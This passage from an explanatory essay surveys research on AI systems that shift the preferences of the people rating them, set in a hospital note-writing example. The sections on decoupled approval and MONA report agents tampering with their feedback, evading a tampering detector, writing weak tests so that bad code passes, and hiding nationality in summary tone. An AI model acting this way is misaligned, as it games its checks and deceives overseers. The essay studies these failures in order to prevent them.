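| Natural-shift | The self who would have been present under inaction | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
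| Constrained | The present self, with influence forbidden | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic | The present self, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Becomes a poet |
| Privileged | One self whom the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous improvement | Every self the system could bring about | Left alone | Left alone |

Real-time reward scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, which protects the person who has to live through it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants when clicking. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. The first total is higher because Bob's satisfaction once he believes the theories outweighs his initial objection.

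A defender of real-time reward could say that if these numbers are right, Bob is better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute, and that neither Bob exaggerates. The first Bob could make inaction the best plan over three steps by changing his −100 to anything below −170. If the believer responded by raising his 100 to 200, the first Bob would have to go below −370, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

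Final reward judges everything by the person's final preferences, on the grounds that people's judgments often improve with experience. Standard RLHF is similar because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. But this objective ignores the preferences a person held earlier. Even over a single step, turning Bob into a believer earns 100 by the believer's standard, while leaving him alone earns 10. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring plan keeps him writing until the last step and then stops. The preferences that count are then those of the Derek who longs to be a poet, and he approves of the years he disliked as an unhappy poet.

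Using the initial reward prevents a person's changed preferences from overruling their original ones. A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains a system on it over long interactions does roughly this. The danger is *lock-in*, where the system has a reason to stop people's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whatever task they do. If a player initially likes delivering plates, a robot serving that preference has a reason to stop the player from putting down a first onion, even when the onion would raise the score, because the player might then start to like onions.

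Maximizing initial reward can also lead an assistant to change the preferences that initial reward is supposed to protect. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. The original Charlie would give this outcome a reward of 0, better than his current −1, but the anxious Charlie who has to live with it gives it −5.

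Natural-shift reward reduces lock-in by using the preferences people would have developed without the system. It respects changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't reward helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone. It can also still lead the system to influence people. Derek would keep his ambition if the system did nothing, so a system optimizing this reward turns him into an unhappy poet. The constrained objective prevents this by allowing only policies under which people's preferences develop as they would have if the system did nothing. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that qualifies is inaction. The constraint would also rule out a tutor or a therapy chatbot whose purpose is to change people.

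Myopic reward removes any reason for the system to change someone now for the sake of later reward, but it also makes the system less capable. The system still has a reason to influence people when that raises its reward immediately, and it makes Derek a poet because his present self wants that.

Privileged reward lets a designer rely on the preferences of the self best placed to judge, but someone has to decide which self that is. Some philosophers have proposed an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Nobody can become that observer, so the designer has to guess what ratings the observer would give. Even a well-chosen self may favour actions that change the person into someone else, as the ambitious Derek does.

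The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, has two requirements. First, every self that the system could bring about must expect the whole policy to be at least as good as inaction by that self's own standard. Second, among the policies that pass, the operator must choose one that cannot be improved for any self without making another worse off. Each of the seven other objectives can produce a policy that some self considers worse than having no system at all.

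This protection usually leaves very little that the system may do, yet it still allows the plan to make Charlie anxious, because the anxious Charlie would be even less satisfied with one unit of water than with two. But Charlie's satisfaction, judged by the standards he holds at each moment, falls from −1 to −5. A plan can therefore be acceptable under every version of a person's preferences and still leave that person less satisfied from day to day.

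### Why changing the planning horizon does not help

An operator might limit how far ahead the system plans, hoping to avoid choosing which version of a stakeholder's preferences should count. Researchers have given conflicting advice on whether to shorten or lengthen this horizon. Carroll and colleagues explain the conflict by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that plans one step ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes ten. It also leaves more time for influence to make up for an initial loss. Bob's first exposure loses 100 points, so under real-time reward it becomes worthwhile only when the horizon is at least three steps. But a longer horizon can also include harms that come too late for a short one to count. Clickbait raises engagement now and lowers trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will serve it, while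 one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the second effect. Suppose a person has two possible selves, outcomes are certain, and the change from the first self to the second is permanent. If the second self can be given a higher long-run average reward than the first, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. The hospital case is similar. By summed min-max scores, style A earns 3 points per period once it has won people over, while C earns 2 without changing anyone.

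No intermediate horizon is safe in general either. In one constructed case, a system earns 1 point per step if it leaves a person alone. If it influences them, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third and a point less in each step after that. Influence is then the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a second case, it is best whenever the horizon is odd, and only then. Carroll and colleagues consider such patterns unlikely in practice. A more realistic worry is that one system can influence people in several ways at once. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might lead a recommender to learn how to make users addicted.

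Tan and colleagues suggest removing the comparison that gives an assistant a reason to influence its user's preferences. Their example is an assistant that might persuade its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. They propose a system that ranks outcomes only when the sequence of instructions is the same, and treats outcomes under different sequences as incomparable. A hospital assistant built this way would compare styles for nurses with given preferences, but it could not count the nurses' later liking for A as a gain over a future in which they never acquired it. Tan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build these systems at scale. Such an assistant would also have no reason to avoid accidental influence.

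### Four objectives in the hospital

The hospital can apply Carroll and colleagues' objectives by treating each period's combined score as the reward. The table gives summed min-max scores for plans that use one style for three periods. Each objective's scores use only the ratings that objective counts.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 7.00 | 5.38 | 6.00 | A |
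| Final | 9.00 | 5.38 | 6.00 | A |
| Initial | 3.00 | 5.38 | 6.00 | C |
| Myopic (next period only) | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.00 | C |

The real-time totals are the same as in the earlier comparison over several periods, where A overtakes C at three periods. Final reward gives A 3 points for every period, even the first, because the people judging are those A has already won over. A would therefore win even over a single period, by 3 points to 2.

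Initial and myopic reward favor C only because the hospital surveyed its staff before the assistant had written anything. If the first survey had followed a period of style A, both objectives would favor A, because everyone would already rank it first. A hospital that adopts initial reward to protect people from influence therefore needs to know how earlier systems have changed their preferences.

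### One vote or several

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to a group by treating the group's combined preferences as the thing that changes. This is convenient, but it hides whose preferences changed. An operator who wants to track those individual changes has to consider several people, each with several possible sets of preferences, and decide how many votes each person gets.

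Suppose two nurses always want style C. A third also wants C now, but any of four experiences would make her want A. With one vote for each possible self, including her current one, A wins by 4 votes to 3. With one vote per person, divided equally among that person's selves, C wins by 2.2 to 0.8. Giving each self a vote gives the most power to the people who are easiest to change. It also lets an analyst add votes by dividing selves more finely, such as by counting the third nurse after a week and after a month as two selves.

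One vote per person is fairer, but it still leaves the question of how to divide the vote. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that individuals choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In the hospital, let the original ratings have weight *w* and the ratings after a period of A have weight 1 − *w*. The combined min-max scores are then

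A: 3 − 2*w*, B: 1.23 + 0.57*w*, C: 2*w*.

Style A wins if *w* is below about 0.69, the compromise style B wins if it is between about 0.69 and 0.85, and C wins if it is higher. Equal weights therefore favour A. For C to win, a hospital that prefers it must give the original ratings nearly six times the weight of the later ones.

Such an average is only as good as its weights, and it works only if a point means the same to each self. Tan and colleagues add that treating a person as a collection of moments ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. A defender can answer that any decision about a changing person favours some selves over others, and that explicit weights at least let people dispute the choice. This is a good reason for the hospital to calculate the thresholds, even if it has no principled way to pick one value of *w*.

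Weights do not solve another problem, which is that nurses will come to like style A only if the hospital uses it. If those future preferences count whether or not the hospital uses style A, preferences that nobody may ever hold can outvote the ones nurses have now. If they count only once nurses hold them, the hospital can create support for style A by adopting it.

### Why unanimity usually leaves only inaction

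Requiring every self to approve a change avoids the need for weights. To see how this rule affects a group, suppose the hospital already uses style B, so inaction means keeping B, and patients get separate notes, so only nurses and administrators are affected. Both groups currently prefer C to B, so their present selves would vote unanimously for the change.

But a period of style A would produce nurses who rate B at 6 and C at 4, and they would object to switching from B to C. Mixing A and C would not satisfy everyone either. The original nurses would accept a mix in place of B only if the assistant used A for at most 1/3 of notes, and the later nurses only if it used A for at least 2/5. The hospital therefore has to keep B because of objections from nurses who may never exist. If it removed style A from the assistant's options, nurses with these preferences could not arise, and the hospital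 could switch to C.

If every self has a veto, proposals quickly become harder to pass as the number of selves grows. Suppose each self had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a proposal. Twenty people with one self each would all approve it about 12 per cent of the time. With three selves each, they would do so about 0.2 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real people's judgments are not independent.

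Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test by construction, so the test will probably recommend inaction in most real cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their objective is conservative, but say that if no action is clearly good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This defence is reasonable for a new chatbot but weaker where the existing arrangement already harms people, because anyone whom that arrangement suits can veto a change.

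### Where the change came from

A less restrictive approach would allow some influence and forbid the rest, but the two cannot be distinguished by the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but will want once she has energy. They give her the same rewards as Bob, yet many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A formula that uses only these rewards must treat the two cases alike, so an operator who wants to separate them needs to know how each person's preferences change.

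Tan and colleagues distinguish preference change through learning and reflection from other kinds. If the nurses come to like style A because they discover that it prevents telephone calls, the hospital can aim for what they would want if well informed, and their later ratings are a better guide to that than their earlier ones. People's preferences also change through drift, adaptation to their circumstances, or deliberate effort, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it. In those cases the later preference need not be better informed than the earlier one, so deciding whether it counts requires another test.

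Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses one such case, in which people unconsciously adjust their preferences to what is available, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls these preferences *adaptive*, distinguishes them from preferences that people change on purpose, and argues that satisfying them is a poor standard for judging social arrangements. The nurses who lowered their rating of C after hearing that the hospital would never adopt it fit this description. On Elster's view, the hospital should not count the resulting rise in B's min-max total as a gain. It could check for such adjustment by making C available again and seeing whether the old rating returns.

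The strongest objection is that this would discount many sensible changes of preference. People who give up an unattainable career and come to value another are not deceiving themselves merely because circumstances prompted the change. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that an adaptive preference can be worth pursuing if the person endorses it. Elster's distinction between unconscious and deliberate change answers part of the objection, but an operator can rarely tell from ratings which kind of change occurred. Elster's argument works better as a reason to investigate a suspicious rise in satisfaction than as a rule for deleting ratings.

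Von Weizsäcker, by contrast, regards adaptation as helpful because it keeps a series of improvements from leading back to where it started. People who instead grew tired of whatever they had might prefer to move from A to B, then to C, then back to A.

His standard of progress may not rank two options when no series of improvements connects them. The nurses rate C higher at first but rate A higher after a period of using it, so whichever style comes first appears to be the right one to keep. A supporter could reply that smaller steps, such as notes that combine features of both styles, might reveal an acceptable path in one direction. If they do not, saying that neither style is better may be more honest than inventing a ranking. Even an acceptable path would not resolve Elster's worry, since each small step could win the nurses' approval by lowering what they hope for.

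### Reflective endorsement

Kanwal and Tran propose testing whether people endorse what has happened to them. They measure how dissatisfied a person is with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences, and require this dissatisfaction to stay below a set tolerance. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would now prefer some readily available change to what happened. The test permits the unpopular checklist that nurses come to value, and it counts against an assistant-drafted message that the sender later regrets. The result depends on when the operator asks, because a sender who is content at the end of the conversation may be ashamed the next morning.

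An obvious objection to this test is that the system helps shape the person who makes the final judgment. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would endorse his own conversion. Final reward has the same problem. But the test limits dissatisfaction instead of giving the system something to maximise, so once people's dissatisfaction is below the tolerance, the system gains nothing by making them more enthusiastic. It could still get below the tolerance by changing the person.

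Kanwal and Tran therefore combine endorsement with other limits. One caps how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy, which for a tutoring system might be a human tutor. Another requires that the factual errors affecting people's preferences not be expected to grow. This second limit distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, although their rewards are identical, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any.

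Endorsement does not settle every case. A nurse who stops minding calls from confused patients has acquired no false belief and may sincerely endorse her new attitude. The cap on change might flag her case, but it would also flag a colleague who had learned something useful. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparison with non-intervention works badly when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and that their framework is harder to apply when many users influence one another. They leave open how to measure endorsement and how much dissatisfaction to tolerate. Endorsement is therefore useful as one condition among several, because on its own it gives too much authority to the person's views after the change.

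### Negotiated norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues question whether developers should align AI with preferences at all. They propose that the people affected by each AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and that developers align the system with those standards. They argue that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It also lets people's values change through reflection or exploration, but does not manipulate them. The hospital's groups might agree that every note must list all medicines, that the assistant must not praise staff to win approval, and that staff must be able to see the other styles on request. These rules would apply whatever the nurses currently thought of style A.

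Tan and colleagues argue that RLHF already partly teaches models a standard, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. Researchers still describe the method as learning preferences.

Stakeholders may not agree on any standard. Tan and colleagues give several replies. Developers could use norms that people would agree to if they bargained, which reduces the need for actual negotiation. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own standard. And people who cannot agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes may still agree on a few limits. The last reply seems right for the hospital, where patients and nurses disagree about style but would probably both reject hidden flattery.

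The assistant can still influence norms through the people who negotiate them. If the hospital revises its norms after a year of style A, the assistant will already have changed the negotiators. Hypothetical bargaining has the same problem, because someone must specify which version of each person is bargaining. Norms still have a practical advantage over ratings. An operator collects ratings constantly and may optimise for them automatically, whereas people revise norms openly and less often, with a chance to ask what has changed their minds and to see that they are choosing which version of their preferences to count.

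Norms may also be too general to settle a decision. The three rules above permit all three styles of note, so the hospital still has to consult its raters and needs some way to choose among the styles.

### Raters as evidence and raters as authorities

How the hospital should consult stakeholders depends on why their ratings matter. Tan and colleagues say that the preferences developers collect are usually only information about what people care about. On this view, a nurse's rating is evidence of whether a note is clear, and the telephone log can show that she is wrong. But some ratings matter because the decision belongs to the rater. A patient's wish to be addressed by surname is not an estimate of something the hospital could check more reliably.

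Tan and colleagues consider giving more weight to the people whom harmful content affects most directly. One justification is that these people have a stronger moral claim, and the other is that they know more about the harm. Only the second justification would weaken if someone else turned out to be better informed.

An assistant's influence can make ratings weaker evidence without reducing any right the raters have to decide. Suppose the assistant has used the same misleading argument to persuade eight nurses that style A prevents calls. As evidence, their agreement is worth little more than one nurse's opinion, because all eight could be wrong for the same reason, so the hospital should check the log. If the decision is the nurses' to make, they still have eight votes. The hospital should correct the misleading argument and ask them again, but it has no right to replace their answer with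 its own estimate of what they ought to want.

A person's authority also has limits. Kanwal and Tran mention that theories of informed consent in medicine separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. Authority over one's own affairs does not extend to other people's. Tan and colleagues give the example of users who would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. The users can speak for their own enjoyment, but copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

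The hospital's single rating of style A mixes these roles, so a rise from 2 to 9 does not show which kind of claim the nurses are making. The hospital could instead ask separately whether the note prevents calls, how tiring it is to use, and whether a confused patient's call matters. On the first question, the better-informed nurse should count for more, whether she is the earlier or the later one. On the second, the nurses who currently do the work have the strongest claim. On the third, neither the earlier nor the later nurses should have the final say, because the patients are the ones who are confused.

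## Measuring and limiting influence on the raters

Whichever version of people's preferences an operator decides to count, it has to measure how much the system has changed them. Preferences also change for other reasons, so surveying users before and after they use the system is not enough. The operator also needs to survey a group of people who did not use the system during the same period.

### A randomised comparison

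Suppose a hospital has 20 wards with ten nurses each, a less simplified case than the running example. The hospital can estimate the influence of style A in four steps.

1. Every nurse rates all three styles before the assistant arrives.
2. The hospital picks ten wards at random. The assistant writes their notes in style A, while staff on the other ten wards go on writing notes by hand.
3. After a month, every nurse rates the same three styles again.
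4. The hospital takes the change on the wards with the assistant and subtracts the change on the wards without it.

| Nurses' average rating of style A | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wards with the assistant | 2.2 | 8.6 | +6.4 |
| Ten wards without it | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |

The estimated influence is 6.4 − 1.5 = 4.9 points. This calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, removes both the 1.5 points of drift and the initial gap of 0.2.

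Subtracting the drift is valid only if both groups would have drifted equally without the assistant. Random assignment makes it reasonable to expect this. If enthusiastic wards had volunteered for the assistant instead, their nurses might have been growing to like style A more anyway, and the calculation would wrongly count that change as the assistant's influence.

The estimate also has a margin of error. If the nurses' individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent, the margin is about 0.6 points either way. If nurses on the same ward share a tenth of the variance, it grows to about 0.8, because changes among ten nurses who talk to each other provide less information than changes among ten strangers. The hospital should look at the spread of the changes as well as the average, since opposite changes can cancel out. It should not draw strong conclusions from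 any one nurse's change, because Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers vary even when no AI is involved.

Some operators cannot withhold a system for long, but they can introduce it in stages. For example, a hospital can introduce the assistant ward by ward in random order and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting, until the last ward joins.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) study a related problem in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. They formally define a system's *deployment effect* as the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. They consider systems such as patient alarms, where a good warning leads staff to prevent the harm, so a model retrained on the results underestimates the risk. They show that if nobody can randomise deployment, a causal model of this general kind is not enough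 to recover what would have happened without the system.

The missing information can come from a *domain pivot*, a set of variables that accounts for the difference between conditions with and without the system and is measured in both. Suppose the hospital never surveyed its nurses before introducing style A but kept a log of telephone calls from patients. If the assistant affected ratings only through the number of calls, the hospital could learn from current data how ratings depend on calls and apply this to the old log. This assumes that the assistant doesn't affect ratings through habit or attachment, the kinds of influence an operator most needs to detect, so the method would be least reliable for them.

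Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020. It found that most evaluations took place before deployment and hardly any afterwards. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and streaming services, have a similar gap. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) list causal inference about recommenders' effects as an important open problem in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis by researchers from universities and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They note that these effects are hard to separate from what people create, watch and share across several platforms.

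### What can break the comparison

Nurses who have the assistant talk to nurses who don't, so its influence can spread to the comparison wards. If these conversations caused the whole 1.5-point rise on those wards, the hospital was wrong to subtract it, and the assistant's influence was 6.4 points instead of 4.9. Assigning the assistant to whole wards reduces this problem but does not remove it when staff from different wards share a canteen. A third group, at a distant hospital without the assistant, would help to separate the effect of these conversations from changes that would have happened anyway. The operator of a popular public chatbot may struggle to find anyone whose friends, colleagues and reading are unaffected by it.

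**Dropouts.** Suppose 20 of the 100 nurses with the assistant stop answering. The rise of 6.4 then describes only the 80 who stayed. If the other 20 did not change their minds, the true average rise is 5.1 and the influence is 3.6. The hospital would have to find them to check this. With a fifth of the ratings missing on a scale from 0 to 10, the group's later average could lie anywhere within a 2-point range. Following up with nurses who leave is therefore more useful than recruiting replacements, who have no earlier rating to compare.

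Nurses without the assistant rate style A from a sample, and they may dislike it because they don't know what it is like to use. Better sampling does not reduce this problem, because an unexposed panel is meant to have no experience of the product.

Suppose the running example included a panel of patients, nurses and administrators who were never exposed to style A. Their ratings would stay where they began.

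| Sum of min-max scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed panel | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Exposed raters | 3.00 | 1.23 | 0.00 |

The panel still rates C above A, but its ratings can't show whether the exposed nurses learned that style A prevents phone calls or merely got used to it. An operator who always sided with the panel would reject every improvement that people appreciate only after trying it.

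To narrow this down, the hospital could show a third group of nurses, who haven't used the assistant, the telephone log for wards that use style A. If their rating of A rises from 2 to 7, information alone can account for 5 points of the exposed nurses' 7-point rise. The other 2 points could come from habit, or from something nurses can learn only by using the notes. Somebody other than the assistant should summarize the log, since otherwise the third group would be reading the assistant's arguments.

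### Penalising predicted shifts

An operator can also try to reduce influence during training. In an early proposal, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted designers to predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users.

The method starts from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network learns to estimate each user's next preferences from this history. Nobody observes preferences directly, so the method assumes a known rule under which people are more likely to pick items they would enjoy more. The network adjusts its estimates until the rule reproduces the recorded choices. It can then simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

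The new recommender trains on these simulated users, with an objective that adds up three measures of engagement:

engagement by current preferences + *ν*₁ × engagement by initial preferences + *ν*₂ × engagement by natural preferences.

"Natural" preferences are those that users would have developed if the recommender had chosen at random. The weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set the strength of the penalty. A system that leads people to like something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

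Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could know. They designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by pushing users towards preferences that made them more predictable. The table gives total engagement per user. The penalised version weights all three terms equally.

| Judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
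|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by 30 per cent, but the penalised system served content that users would have liked with or without its influence.

These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the recommender trained on the learned model of those users instead, the penalised version did nearly as well, but the model greatly overestimated the version without a penalty, predicting a total of 7.17 across the three measures when the actual total was 3.36. The model still ranked the two systems correctly, so it could help a designer choose between them, but it would understate the harm of the worse one.

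In the running example, the same objective changes the hospital's choice. "Natural" preferences here are those staff would have had without style A. Once staff are used to A, A scores 3 by their current preferences and 1 by each of the other two sets, for a total of 5. C scores 2 by all three, for a total of 6. The hospital would therefore keep C, even if staff had come to like A for excellent reasons. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method penalises harmless shifts, because it flags any change outside a short list the designer trusts.

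Random recommendations are also an imperfect stand-in for natural change, because people still react to what they see even when the recommender has no strategy. A hospital that chose styles at random would use A a third of the time, and A is the style that changes what the nurses want.

### Ignoring the path through preferences

A penalty discourages every kind of preference change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim more narrowly for a system that has no incentive either to change preferences or to keep them fixed. They call preferences *delicate* when designers cannot say which ones people ought to have and a system could easily do harm by steering them.

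To apply the method, the designer draws a causal graph in which an action affects the reward along several paths. For example, a note affects a nurse's rating through its content and, over time, by changing what she wants. The designer then picks a default policy, estimates how her preferences would have developed under it, and computes the reward of every possible action using those estimated preferences. As a result, the system's reward increases if it writes a better note, but not if it makes the nurse easier to please.

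Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but to use it the agent must first push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent that scores its actions as if the person stayed on the path takes the long path and earns 9 fewer points. If the person falls in by accident, this second agent uses the short path.

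That last behaviour matters for ratings because a system that never aims to change people can still change them and then adapt to the result. In the two-group illustration, suppose the operator treats each latest survey of the groups' wants as fixed and serves their average. The operator has no incentive to shift anyone, but this is the same retraining that ended at 5.33 when the groups first wanted 2 and 6. The method prevents only the further move to 5.85, which happens when an operator takes its influence into account when planning. Always using the first survey would keep the system at 4, but the system could then never respond to changes of mind it didn't cause.

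Farquhar and colleagues found the same leftover drift in a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their method slowed the change in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. It did not stop the change, and even completely random recommendations moved preferences somewhat. They conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad, and nobody has a general way to prove that.

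The method also requires isolating the part of an action's effect that runs along chosen causal paths. For effects more than one step ahead, experiments cannot do this without further assumptions. Designers can make such assumptions in a simulator because they wrote its rules, but with real people they would have to trust a model of how preferences form.

### Asking about one action while taking another

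*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers systems that interfere with their own feedback. One motivating example is a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction and learns to make the user easier to satisfy.

In ordinary training, a system receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so any distortion the action causes in the feedback counts in that action's favour. *Decoupled approval* breaks this connection by drawing two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The system carries out only the first, asks for feedback on the second, and is trained on that feedback.

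For example, suppose staff would honestly give style A a 2 and style C a 4, but reading any style A note puts them in a good mood that adds 5 points to their next rating, whatever they are rating. Ordinary training gives A a score of 7 and C a score of 4, so it favours A. With decoupling, staff are equally likely to be in that mood when asked about either style. If the assistant writes in each style half the time, both scores rise by 2.5 points on average, to 4.5 for A and 6.5 for C, which preserves the true gap of 2. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling works whenever the distortion adds the same amount to every answer.

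The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent earned points for collecting apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training plus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
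| Approval of each action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained with decoupled approval scored about 7 per cent lower than agents trained on feedback they could not tamper with. With a different learning algorithm, the tampering rate was 12 per cent and the drop in score was larger. Much of the improvement came from the approval itself, which a supervisor gives for an action's overall merit and the agent maximises one step at a time. The supervisor in these tests was a pre-trained network that judged actions accurately. People might be less accurate, especially when judging an action that the agent did not take.

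Preference change usually violates the assumption behind the proof, because it favours particular options. A period of style A raises the nurses' rating of A by 7 points and lowers their rating of C by 4. Suppose the assistant chooses only between these two, and nurses always judge by whichever style they used last. Ordinary training compares a 9 for A with an 8 for C and picks A. With decoupling, if the assistant writes in style A a fraction *p* of the time, the averages are

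A: 2 + 7*p*, C: 8 − 4*p*.

C is ahead as long as *p* is below about 0.55. Decoupling therefore protects the nurses' original preference while A is uncommon, but once A is in general use, questions about either style go to nurses whose preferences A has already changed.

### Short horizons and long-sighted approval

Style A wins in the hospital only because a plan can accept one bad period for the sake of later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the system's reason to make such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises

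reward now + expected rewards later.

A MONA system maximises

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action,

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in future. The system can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

In the first period, style A trails C by 1 point in summed min-max scores, so MONA chooses C unless the overseer adds more than a point of extra approval for A. The overseer can use this approval to separate two cases that the ratings cannot distinguish, adding it if they understand that nurses will come to value the fewer calls and withholding it if they see only that nurses will get used to A.

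The Google DeepMind researchers tested MONA on small tasks where an early step could corrupt the judging of a later one. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in this artificial data. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, but with MONA it did not.

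MONA gives up reward almost by definition, and it cannot learn good strategies that no overseer would have anticipated. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, whose failures they consider limited and easier to catch by monitoring. MONA also does not eliminate sycophancy, because a flattering reply wins approval in one step. The system still has an incentive to sway the overseer, and in a feedback programme the overseers are often the raters.

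### Designing the feedback programme

An operator who cannot change the training method can still change how it collects and uses ratings, most simply by fixing the normalisation before launch. In the running example, recomputing the min-max endpoints after the period of A lowers B's total among exposed raters but not in the panel. The difference-in-differences estimate of influence on B would then be −0.56, even though nobody's rating of B has changed. With endpoints fixed at the start, the estimates are +3.67 for A, 0 for B and −1.67 for C. Fixing the normalisation in advance also stops the operator from choosing whichever formula makes the result look best.

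Exposed and unexposed scores should appear side by side. If 90 per cent of raters use the assistant, a pooled average on the fixed scale gives A 4.30 and C 0.50, which hides the panel's preference for C. The operator can act on the ratings with more confidence when the two groups agree, and has a reason to check the telephone log before deciding when they don't.

Rotating panels replace some raters each round with people who have not used the system. This can both measure the loop and slow it. In the two-group illustration, the original average is 4. If half of each group's raters are always newcomers who hold the group's original wants, retraining settles at 4.5 instead of 5.33. Comparing newcomers with long-serving raters also shows whether time on a panel changes how people answer. However, the operator runs out of newcomers as the product spreads, and has to decide how much to discount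 their ratings for inexperience.

Delayed ratings are one way to measure the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weight heavily after the GPT-4o episode. They penalise flattery that users regret, but they also reward any influence that lasts. Relying on later outcomes carries another risk. In the loan experiment, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after each action, using a fixed copy of the decision-making model, the hidden signals returned even though the system still optimised one step at a time.

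Delayed ratings and the unexposed panel are safer as checks on a finished model than as part of its training. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the tampering detector worked on an agent that had never trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. This protection weakens if an operator keeps producing new versions until one passes.

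OpenAI has announced a change of this sort. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company plans to let behavioural problems block a launch and has promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI still defends thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This is a good reason to investigate complaints, but a weaker reason to train a model to get praise.

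These announcements came within weeks of the failed update, so they describe intentions rather than results. To test the new weighting, researchers could randomly assign users to a model trained with or without it, record what both groups want beforehand, and ask them again months later. Higher satisfaction alone would not show that the new weighting worked, because users would also be more satisfied if the model had made them easier to please.

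Somebody has to decide what to do when exposed and unexposed raters disagree, and the people who run or use the system are poorly placed to do it. A hospital could give the decision to a small body whose members do not work with the assistant. Before launch, this body would fix the rating scale, choose the baseline (a moral decision as well as a technical one) and decide which wards go without the assistant. Afterwards, it would hear from nurses who have used style A and check their reasons against the log. Its members would know less about the notes than the nurses do, and they would take longer to decide than it takes to calculate an automatic score. The operator also could not train the assistant on their verdicts, because that would make them raters too and reward the assistant for influencing them.
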